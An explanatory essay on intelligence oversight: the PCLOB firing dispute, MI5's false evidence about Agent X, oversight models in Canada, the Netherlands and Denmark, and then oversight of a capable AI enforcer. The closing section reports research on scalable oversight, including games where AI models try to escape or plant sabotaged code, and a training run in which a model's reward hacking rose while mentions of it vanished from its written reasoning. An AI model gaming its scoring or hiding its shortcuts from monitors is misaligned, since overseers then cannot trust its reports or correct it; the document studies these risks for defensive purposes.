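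This was the board's second such gap. It had lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018, after resignations and expired terms left Collins as its only member. Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 without a new report from the board. According to POGO's *Key government privacy watchdog muzzled during surveillance debate*, the board could not even replace departing staff, because only the chair can hire and there was no chair. A president can therefore disable the board by leaving seats empty, which a rule against dismissal would not prevent.

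A board without a quorum can still do some work. In 2017, as POGO reported, its staff kept working on projects the members had already approved and filing the reports required by law. A single member can also testify and give personal opinions. In May 2025 the board released a staff report on facial recognition at airports, a project under way when the Democrats left. But the remaining member and the staff cannot issue findings or recommendations in the board's name or open new investigations, even if the agencies start a new programme.

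### What Congress wrote in 2007

LeBlanc and Felten won at first. On 21 May 2025 Walton ruled that the president could remove them only for good cause, such as misconduct, which nobody had alleged.

The 2007 law contains no such rule, which weakened the two men's case. Walton accepted that a six-year term does not by itself protect anyone, since courts have long treated a fixed term as the longest an official may serve, not a guarantee that he will serve all of it. He also accepted that it counted against them that Congress had rewritten the law and still left out any protection.

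The statute did not mention protection from dismissal, but Judge Walton found it in the board's structure and purpose. Congress had removed the words that let members serve "at the pleasure of the President", ended the president's supervision of the board, and required members from more than one party. It had also told the board to criticise the executive branch and report to Congress. Walton concluded that members could not do this job if the president could dismiss them for doing it. Other courts had assumed that members of the Federal Election Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission were protected, although their statutes were silent too.

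The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 1 July 2025, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, three of the court's judges suspended Walton's order. They thought the government would probably win, because Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a limit when a law didn't state one, but only for bodies that decide cases as courts do, whereas PCLOB analyses and advises.

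Later that month the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. It then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered the removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

### The Slaughter decision

The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business practices, does have a statute that lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress relied on the decision for ninety years when it set up independent agencies.

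On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the limit by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it on his behalf. The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution does not mention a power of removal, and that its framers and early interpreters had disagreed about who held it.

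The decision does not directly settle PCLOB's case, because the majority left room for offices that exercise "no part of the executive power". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing people. PCLOB does none of these things.

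But the majority did not say that a purely advisory watchdog falls outside the president's control. Roberts's examples of offices that might lack executive power were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from firing because of the bank's distinct history. The privacy board, created in 2004, has no comparable history. In October the justices also refused to hear the case of a dismissed National Labor Relations Board member, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

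### Should a president be able to dismiss his watchdogs?

The argument for removal is that voters can punish the president for what the executive branch does, but not an official who serves a fixed term and whom nobody can dismiss. The D.C. Circuit panel thought forcing the president to keep such officials breaks the link between voters and the government they elected. Roberts added that agencies free of the president's control often end up taking direction from Congress instead. A president might also reasonably object to giving his most sensitive secrets to people he does not trust. Twenty states and Arizona's legislature filed a brief supporting the government.

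The argument against removal is that when a president dismisses a watchdog, voters may lose the information they need to judge him. A dismissed regulator's replacement, by contrast, can carry out the new president's policies, and voters can judge the results. LeBlanc and Felten argued that they were removed to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate". That motive is hard to prove because the White House gave no reason, but the removals did leave the board without a quorum. Members of Congress (2025) and the privacy scholar Peter Swire (2025, *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees*) filed briefs supporting the two men.

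Accountability to voters is a good reason to let a president choose who makes policy, but a weak reason to let him choose who reports on whether his agencies obey the law, particularly when those agencies act in secret and voters have few other ways to learn what they do. But this is an argument about how Congress should have designed the board. The government has the better legal case, because Congress knew how to protect officials from dismissal and did not protect the board's members.

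The dispute returned to the appeals court in November 2026. James urged the judges to protect the board on 13 November. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a panel was weighing removals at two little-known boards. No ruling had appeared by early December.

Even if Felten and LeBlanc won their lawsuit, it would change less than they had hoped. Felten could have stayed only until January 2026, so only LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028, could return. The board would then have two members, including the one Trump left in place, which is still too few for a quorum.

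### What Congress could do instead

Congress could lower the board's quorum or let a single member open investigations, so that dismissals would not stop its work. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for Congress to restrain commissions after *Slaughter*, since a regulator without enough members cannot regulate. But a quorum rule for an oversight board helps the president, who may be content if the board cannot act.

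Congress could also move the board out of the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The president probably could not dismiss the members of a privacy board that belonged to Congress, but the board might lose much of its access because the intelligence agencies would be dealing with outsiders. Congress's own auditors already have that independence, and the CIA denied them access for more than forty years.

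## Oversight designs in other countries

Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Denmark differ on who may read an agency's records and who may stop an operation. In all four, ministers answer to parliament for the agencies, so Congress could not simply copy their arrangements. But their experience helps show how much an overseer can find out without asking the agency.

### United Kingdom: two approvals for a warrant

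Under a 2016 law, a minister must issue a warrant for the most intrusive kinds of British surveillance, and a serving or retired senior judge must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the warrant can take effect first, and the judge has up to three working days to decide. These judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which, unlike the FISA court, also employs inspectors who visit the agencies and check how they have used their powers.

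The judges mostly see what the agency puts in its application. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept some intercepted material for years. People at MI5 knew of serious problems with deleting the material, but the ministers and judges approving its warrants did not. IPCO learned of the problems only in 2019, when MI5 reported them.

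The second approval does not cover MI5's use of informers, whom it authorises itself. Oversight of informers depends on the inspectors. According to IPCO (2025), MI5 gives them a complete list of the informers it has authorised, and they choose which cases to examine. They had never examined the case of a man known as Agent X before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to them about him because the BBC was about to expose him.

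### How MI5 misled two courts and its watchdog

The BBC reporter Daniel De Simone had found that X was a violent extremist who had abused two partners. X had tried to frighten one of them, known in court as Beth, by telling her that he worked for MI5. In January 2022 the attorney general asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, stated that MI5 had kept to its policy with De Simone of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an informer. This was false, because in June 2020 MI5's head of communications had telephoned De Simone and told him that X was an informer, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a programme.

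Part of the case took place in secret, without the BBC or its lawyers, so the court appointed special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded side. They did their job well. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) reproduces the eleven questions the advocates sent about the calls, including whether anyone had taken notes and how Witness A could be so sure. The government replied five days before the main hearing that no notes existed and that MI5 had no policy of making notes of all such calls. But MI5's media policy required staff to write up every contact with a journalist.

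The government also argued that if MI5 had confirmed X's role, someone would have recorded it, and that the BBC had not said otherwise. But De Simone had told the court that Witness A's account differed from his memory of the calls. He could not answer the government's argument because he didn't know about it, and the special advocates could not freely consult him once they had seen the secret evidence. Outside advocates can achieve little by asking good questions if only the agency is allowed to answer them.

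The inspectors had a better source in X's file, which they read in August 2022, and they concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about him. MI5 denied this when it received the draft report in February 2023. In December 2023 the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, wrote that he still thought the inspectors were right, and asked for records made at the time. MI5 had none, but it sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding from its final report of March 2024. It has since pointed out that it kept its criticism of MI5's poor records, and that this mattered more for its purposes than whether anyone had told the BBC.

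But the change also affected Beth's lawsuit against MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where MI5 argued that it could not confirm X's role even to her in private. Singh (2025) explains in *Beth v Security Service* that the tribunal's own lawyer had seen IPCO's correspondence with MI5 but did not pursue the matter because she felt she could not question IPCO's conclusion. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled for MI5, citing the High Court's earlier acceptance of MI5's evidence.

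The High Court, IPCO and the tribunal thus seemed to confirm one another, but all three relied on one MI5 officer's memory. The same problem arises when several overseers share one briefing, but here IPCO had started with its own source and gave it up.

### How it came out, and what followed

De Simone told MI5 in November 2024 that he planned to report the truth. Government lawyers answered that MI5 stood by its entire account and invited him to produce evidence. On 13 December, MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to a recording of one of the calls. MI5 admitted the error to the High Court in January 2025 and to IPCO in March, two years after the inspectors first reported it.

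The home secretary and MI5's director general appointed a former senior government lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, to find out what had happened. He concluded that nobody had lied and the head of communications had misremembered. MI5's internal inquiry also found no deliberate deception. In July 2025 the High Court ruled that both investigations had serious procedural flaws and that it could not rely on their conclusions. At the court's suggestion, the prime minister directed IPCO to investigate.

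That inquiry reached a very different result. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer who spoke to De Simone knew throughout what he had done, and others at MI5 knew too. MI5's file on X contained evidence that should have made people check. The report says one senior officer repeatedly told "lies", as Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) notes. IPCO had itself been misled in the case, which gave it a motive to be severe but also a reason not to accept MI5's word again.

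MI5 apologised, started a reform programme, and paid Beth compensation to settle her claim. The home secretary promised stronger oversight, according to *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (Lawless, 2026). But on 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any officer would not be in the public interest. The police may still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, according to *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (The Straits Times, 2026).

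The legal commentator David Allen Green, in *Spies and judges*, found much of the court's reasoning unconvincing. The judges said a fine would take money from fighting terrorism. Green replied that courts fine water companies and charities despite the same objection. The judges also said they were not well placed to test the evidence, and Green replied that this is a court's job. He accepted that they could not simply adopt IPCO's findings, which are disputed. Even so, an officer deciding whether to correct a false statement now knows of a case where the deception came out, an official inquiry called it lying, and no court has punished anyone.

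The tribunal called for unannounced inspections in future cases to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025). The proposed remedy does not depend on penalties.

### Canada: one reviewer for every department

Until 2019, one body reviewed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which collects intelligence on threats to the country, and another reviewed Canada's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart of the NSA. Neither could follow information once it passed to an agency it did not review. Parliament replaced both with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine national security work in any department and see any record except cabinet confidences.

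The new agency's access varies more in practice than its legal rights do. Its staff have their own offices inside CSIS headquarters and can search CSIS systems themselves. In its early annual reports, it complained that the signals agency would not give it comparable access. When the signals agency's employees run the searches, reviewers have to trust that they are being shown all the results, and the employees learn what the reviewers are interested in.

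The best evidence for independent review in Canada comes from the years before the merger. CSIS needs warrants from the Federal Court, which hears its applications in secret and, like the FISA court, relies on a duty of candour. In 2013 Justice Richard Mosley ruled that CSIS had breached this duty. It had obtained warrants to intercept, from inside Canada, the communications of Canadians abroad, without telling the court that it would also ask allied countries to help. Mosley found out because the signals agency's reviewer had mentioned the matter in a public annual report, which led him to call the government's lawyers back to explain.

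Three years later Justice Simon Noël found another breach. Since 2006 CSIS had been keeping data, collected while monitoring its targets, about the communications of people who posed no threat, and it had never properly told the court it was doing so. The court again learned of this from an annual report, this time by the body that reviewed CSIS.

In both cases the reviewer had access to an agency's internal workings but no power to give it orders. The court had that power but not the access, and the published report gave it information from inside the agency, apparently without anyone planning this.

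However, the problem continued after it was exposed. In 2020 Justice Patrick Gleeson ruled that CSIS had again breached its duty by not telling the court that some of the information supporting its warrant applications had probably come from illegal activity, such as paying sources involved in terrorism. The government asked the new review agency to investigate. The agency reported in 2022 that CSIS had not treated preparing warrant applications as a specialised skill, and that its staff struggled to get clear, timely legal advice. If that is right, some of the failures came from disorganisation, which harsher rulings alone would not fix.

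### Netherlands: approval by a board with an engineer

In 2018 the Netherlands began requiring its intelligence agencies to get approval from a three-member board before using certain powers, including hacking and tapping internet cables. Two members have experience as judges and the third is a technical expert. A minister must first give permission, and the operation cannot start if the board finds that permission unlawful. The technical member can ask, for example, whether breaking into a company's server would expose its other customers, a risk that a judge might not notice in an application.

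The Dutch board rejected only a small share of requests, but the agencies complained that it slowed them down. A foreign hacking group can move to a new server within hours, and each move could require another application. The national audit office partly supported the complaint in 2021, finding that the new law had reduced the agencies' effectiveness. It also blamed the government for passing the law without properly working out what implementing it would require.

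A temporary Dutch law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks from before an operation to while it is running. In investigations of countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands, the agencies can follow a known target to a new server without applying again. A separate review committee supervises the operation and can order the agencies to stop and delete what they collected. The law also lets the agencies appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the approval board's technical member, resigned over the proposed law in 2022 because he thought it would remove much of the board's power to assess technical risks in advance.

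Hubert had a point, since an order to delete data cannot undo the damage a break-in did to someone else's computer. But the approval board relied on the agencies' written requests and their answers to its questions, while the review committee has direct access to the agencies' systems and can compare what an agency promised with what it is doing. For a fast-moving operation, this may be more useful than a second reading of the application, provided the committee has enough technical staff to keep monitoring it.

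### Denmark: an accusation that did not hold up

Danish law lets the Intelligence Oversight Board obtain any information it requests from the military intelligence service and enter the service's premises. But it was insiders who brought the board a large amount of material about the service in November 2019. In August 2020 the board announced that the service had withheld important information from it since 2014 and given it false information. The board also said the service risked unlawfully collecting Danes' communications. The defence minister suspended the head of the service and several other officials.

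Parliament set up a commission of three judges, which in December 2021 rejected the board's main criticisms. It found no basis for holding the suspended officials responsible. Most of its report is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board misread the documents, the commission interpreted the law more permissively, or witnesses gave information that was missing from the files.

The case is a reason not to count every accusation by a watchdog as a success. Documents chosen by insiders may leave out an innocent explanation, just as an agency's briefing may leave out evidence of wrongdoing. A right to enter the agency's building also helps little if the board does not know which system to inspect.

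### What overseers could see for themselves

| Overseer | What it could see without relying on the agency's answers | How the main problem emerged |
|---|---|---|
| British judges approving warrants | Very little beyond the application | MI5 reported itself |
| British inspectors | Files on informers, chosen from MI5's list | They found it in the file, and a reporter's recording later proved it |
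| Canadian review agency | CSIS systems, but less at the signals agency | Its predecessors' public reports alerted the court |
| Dutch approval board | Very little beyond the request | No comparable scandal |
| Dutch review committee | The agencies' systems | No comparable scandal |
| Danish oversight board | Premises and records, if it knew where to look | Insiders came forward, but a commission rejected the criticism |

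Direct access to an agency's records looks like the most useful of these features, because it gave the British inspectors the right answer more than two years before MI5 admitted it. But the inspectors eventually believed a confident denial over what they had read. Access is of limited use when officials keep no records, though a missing record can itself be a warning. The inspectors took it as a warning, whereas MI5 told the court that the lack of a record showed that nothing had happened.

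Four countries are too few to rank the designs, and their courts and agencies differ in many other ways. The comparison also favours countries whose failures have not become public. The Dutch system may look best because it works well, or because any failures have stayed hidden. If De Simone had not recorded his phone call with MI5, Britain's official record would still be that MI5 had never confirmed X's role to the BBC.

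## Overseeing an enforcer more capable than its overseers

MI5's false account of Agent X collapsed because a reporter had recorded a phone call, and anyone who heard the recording could tell the account was wrong. Overseers have often lacked evidence, but they could usually understand it once they had it. Overseers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that understood its work better than they did might be unable to make sense of the evidence even when they had it.

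Suppose governments agreed to ban a dangerous activity, such as making a particular virus, and gave an AI system the job of detecting violations worldwide. Like an intelligence agency, the system would need to collect a lot of information, act fast and keep many of its methods secret. Nobody has built such an enforcer, but one argument in philosophy implies that the world may eventually need something like it.

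### The argument for a very strong enforcer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

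Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

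Threatening punishment would not deter people who don't care what happens to them, so the state would have to intercept them. To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearers are doing and sends suspicious scenes to human officers, who can dispatch the police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

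Bostrom's sketch has one sentence on overseeing these officers, which assigns the job to AI tools and humans. But he takes the danger of abuse seriously. Such a system could help a despot survive a rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and a world government controlled by the wrong people might stay in power permanently. Because states might have only hours or days of warning of a black ball, they would have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby, which Bostrom acknowledges risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

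His main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building this, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He also does not say whether the surveillance would be worth having overall. His argument gives a reason to want a strong enforcer but leaves most of the oversight problem unsolved.

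### What human overseers have relied on

People inside agencies have exposed or stopped much of what outsiders missed. Snowden leaked the order for telephone records, and the officials who objected to STELLARWIND in 2004 were ready to resign together. An agency with thousands of employees is likely to include a few who will refuse. An AI enforcer might consist of thousands of copies of one model, which would probably all object to the same orders or to none. A perfectly obedient system would also be dangerous, because a president who could run a secret programme without officials would not have to worry about their resignations.

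Overseers have also relied on officials' fear of losing their jobs, budgets or freedom. An AI system has no career to lose, and its overseers could threaten to retrain it or switch it off only if the world could manage without it for a while. Overseers who can alter a system directly have less need to deter it, provided they notice that something is wrong.

Rival institutions of similar ability have been a third support for oversight. Justice Department lawyers could challenge the NSA because they understood the law at least as well as its own lawyers did. Another AI system might be able to challenge an AI enforcer in the same way, but if one company trained both on similar data, they could share blind spots, as several overseers might if they all relied on a single briefing.

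Finally, officials could explain themselves to an overseer willing to put in the time. Senator Rockefeller could not judge the wiretapping programme on his own, but he probably could have with help from a lawyer and a technician. Advisers may not be able to help an overseer judge a system whose reasoning people can't follow.

### Secret AI inside secret agencies

Intelligence agencies have already begun to use AI that their own staff don't fully understand. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box", because classification keeps the public from seeing the decision, and even the officials who use the software can't see how it reaches its results. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she gives the example of Defense Department software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box'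 of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, describes the agencies as racing to adopt such tools.

Deeks argues that AI will make every part of overseeing secret activities harder. Overseers already struggle to learn whether an operation was lawful, and they will also have to work out whether using a particular tool was lawful. To judge whether a decision was wise, they will need to know how good the software's predictions were. When something goes wrong, officials may blame the software. Officials may also be unable to justify a decision, even in a closed hearing, because they don't know why the software recommended it.

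She proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require reports on its use. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, which would address Zegart's complaint that members of Congress lack expertise. Requiring a senior official to sign for each risky use would be valuable because software cannot take responsibility. But presidents have used loose wording in the covert action law to delay telling Congress, so a new statute would need to be more tightly written.

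Deeks would also rely on foreign allies and technology companies, which often know what an agency is doing and can refuse to help. This is promising because Section 702 surveillance depends on companies' cooperation. But allies and companies have leverage only while the agency needs them, and a very capable enforcer might need them less.

### Checks that require less understanding

An overseer who cannot follow an enforcer's reasoning can still check whether it stayed within its permissions, if it keeps records that it cannot edit. The White House computer system kept copies of Oliver North's messages, whereas the FBI's search filter left no record for anyone to check. An AI enforcer could send a copy of every search to machines run by several governments. Inspectors could then see that nobody had authorised a search of someone's email, even if they did not know why the enforcer had made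 it.

Permission can also expire by default. A sunset in a statute depends on people obeying it, but an AI system could be built to need a new digital key each month to run. The designers should avoid two features of the American system: the transition clause that kept Section 702 surveillance going after the law lapsed, and the quorum rule that keeps the privacy board from acting when too many of its seats are empty. If the overseers disappear, the enforcer should stop. To keep one government from extracting concessions by refusing to renew, the designers could split the key so that any five of seven governments could renew it. But switching off a system that prevents catastrophes is itself dangerous, so governments may renew the key every month without checking the system.

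A narrow mandate makes violations easier to recognise. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and he suggests starting with limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. An enforcer that checks DNA orders has no reason to store telephone calls, so an inspector who found stored calls would need no expertise to see that something was wrong. The NSA's watch lists could grow to include protesters partly because the agency was already intercepting the messages. But a narrow enforcer will miss dangers that nobody thought to include in its mandate.

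Overseers can also pay someone capable to argue against the enforcer, as British courts do with special advocates. The judge then has to choose between two explanations. This may be easier than producing one, and AI researchers have been testing whether it is.

### How to prove that secret orders are being followed

Cryptography can make secret records much harder to falsify. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a system for the sealed court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data in criminal cases. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts often forget to unseal them. Police had also arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor in 2016 for using forged signatures of judges to run an illegal wiretap for about a year.

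The system's basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope on public display. Nobody else can read the document, and its owner cannot swap it for another. In a well-known version, a judge converts the document into a number *D*, picks a random secret number *r* and publishes

*c* = *g*ᴰ × *h*ʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Nobody can learn anything about the document from the published number, *c*, because for any other document some value of *r* would give the same *c*. To cheat, the judge would have to find that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do so.

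The other important tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose an agency wants to prove that its request to a company names the same email account as the judge's order. The judge's commitment to the account is *c*₁ = *g*ᴰ*h*ʳ, and the agency's is *c*₂ = *g*ᴰ*h*ˢ. If the accounts match, dividing one by the other cancels *g*ᴰ and leaves *h*ʳ⁻ˢ. The judge has given the agency *r* along with the order, so the agency can show that it knows *r* − *s* without revealing it:

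1. The agency picks a random number *k* and publishes *t* = *h*ᵏ.
2. A checker picks a random number *e*.
3. The agency replies with *z* = *k* + *e*(*r* − *s*).
4. The checker confirms that *h*ᶻ = *t* × (*c*₁/*c*₂)ᵉ.

The random *k* hides the secret. An agency that named a different account could pass the check only by guessing *e* in advance. Frankle and colleagues use a newer kind of proof that the agency posts once and anyone can check later.

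The system combines these tools with a public ledger, which people can add to but not edit. When a judge issues a sealed order, the court posts a commitment to the order, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request, with a proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. When the seal expires, the court opens its commitment, and anyone can confirm that the document is the original. If the court refuses, the public can see that too, as MIT News explained.

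The courts can also publish totals without any judge revealing their own figure. In this simplified example, two judges each split their number of orders into three random-looking shares and send one share to each of three courts.

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 52 | −81 | 36 | 7 |
| Judge with 4 orders | 10 | 25 | −31 | 4 |
| Sum | 62 | −56 | 5 | 11 |

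Each court adds up the shares it received, and the three sums give the correct total of 11. The real design uses twelve appeals courts, and a judge's figure stays secret unless all twelve pool their shares. Frankle and colleagues found the method fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) had already addressed a harder problem, in which both the rules and the records are secret, using the FISA court as its example. Under its scheme, an agency could prove that its secret records obeyed a secret rule. The agency could not backdate a record or delete one without accountability, and a variant would make it pay a fee for violations without revealing what they were.

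### What the proofs leave out

A proof can cover only what somebody has recorded. Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can force people to log events honestly. If an agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can report the mismatch. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. This weakness is serious because some telephone companies helped the NSA with STELLARWIND.

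The design also assumes that courts follow the procedure, and it does not check whether the facts behind an order are true. The surveillance of Carter Page would have passed its checks because the FBI had a signed order each time. Similarly, proving that an agency obeyed a secret rule does little good if the rule itself is flawed, as John Yoo's legal opinion on STELLARWIND was.

The method's great attraction for overseeing an AI enforcer is that people can check a proof without understanding the system that produced it. But if the same system ran the sensors and wrote the log, it could make the sensor data match the log, just as an agency and a company could if they colluded. Other parties would have to keep independent records of what they saw. Frankle and colleagues also assume that everyone involved has limited computing power. A system that discovered a much faster way to solve the underlying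 mathematical problem could make its cryptographic commitments appear to match any document it chose.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

AI researchers study this question under the name of scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a usually more capable "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

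1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent.

The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the original Guard on a public leaderboard, which they used to measure general ability. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to work, so a chain of three checks that each work 90 percent of the time succeeds only 73 percent of the time.

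| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than a coin toss. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost no advantage. In the sabotage game, general ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because stronger models wrote sabotage that worked, though they hid it no better.

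The games are a long way from reality. The models played their parts because they were prompted to, and another model narrated the escapes as part of a story. But Engels and colleagues point out that the risk builds with repetition. If each round of oversight has a 1 percent chance of failing permanently, the chance that the overseers are still in control falls to half after about 69 rounds. At 10 percent, it takes fewer than seven rounds, or little over half a year for an enforcer that needs monthly approval.

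Human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, participants read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not improve.

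A Gang of Eight briefing resembles the single-adviser setup, so the result supports letting overseers hear from an opposing adviser too. Combining several people's weighted votes also raised accuracy, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. These groups were still wrong more than a third of the time, which is far too often for deciding whether to trust a global enforcer.

Weaker AI judges gained less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though chance could explain the fall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain such mixed results. In its tests on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked much less once a critic joined, and took its statements on trust. Britain's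 inspectors made a similar mistake when they dropped their correct finding because MI5 denied it. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so an overseer with little money could start with that.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks one model's answer with a series of tests. The guarantee depends on how often a test passes a false claim and how often the person performs a test wrongly. If these rates are 30 and 10 percent, a false claim passes one round at most 40 percent of the time, and all of five independent rounds at most about 1 percent of the time. The person doesn't have to understand the model, but the rounds must be independent and someone has to know the error rates.

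AI companies don't seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no leading company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Results from training are mixed. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 experiment in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task properly, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

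### Penalising what a system writes down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers something like an agency's internal memos. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of terms related to hacking the score fell by 61 percent during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

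This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence.

The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training favours whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid it either by not taking the shortcut or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. The CIA responded similarly to the risk of exposure when it planned denials and kept opening mail. Google's approach is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Overseers can still read the reasoning and investigate what they find, but they have to be careful about using it to train the model, or the reasoning will become a less reliable source.

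### Where the comparison with agencies breaks down

Overseers can test an AI system in ways they could never test the CIA. They can run a copy of it on thousands of invented cases before giving it any power, and they can replay a real decision with one fact changed, such as a suspect's nationality, to see whether the outcome changes. The Justice Department's auditors had only 29 FBI files to examine, whereas 3,000 tests without a serious error would be enough to rule out a serious error rate of 0.1 percent.

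An AI system may also lack the motives that made agencies hard to control. Officials hid programmes to protect their careers, their budgets and the presidents they served. A system without such interests might report its own mistakes more reliably than agencies report theirs to the FISA court. But Google's training run suggests that training can produce concealment without any ambition, and the people who own or command the system will still have the usual motives.

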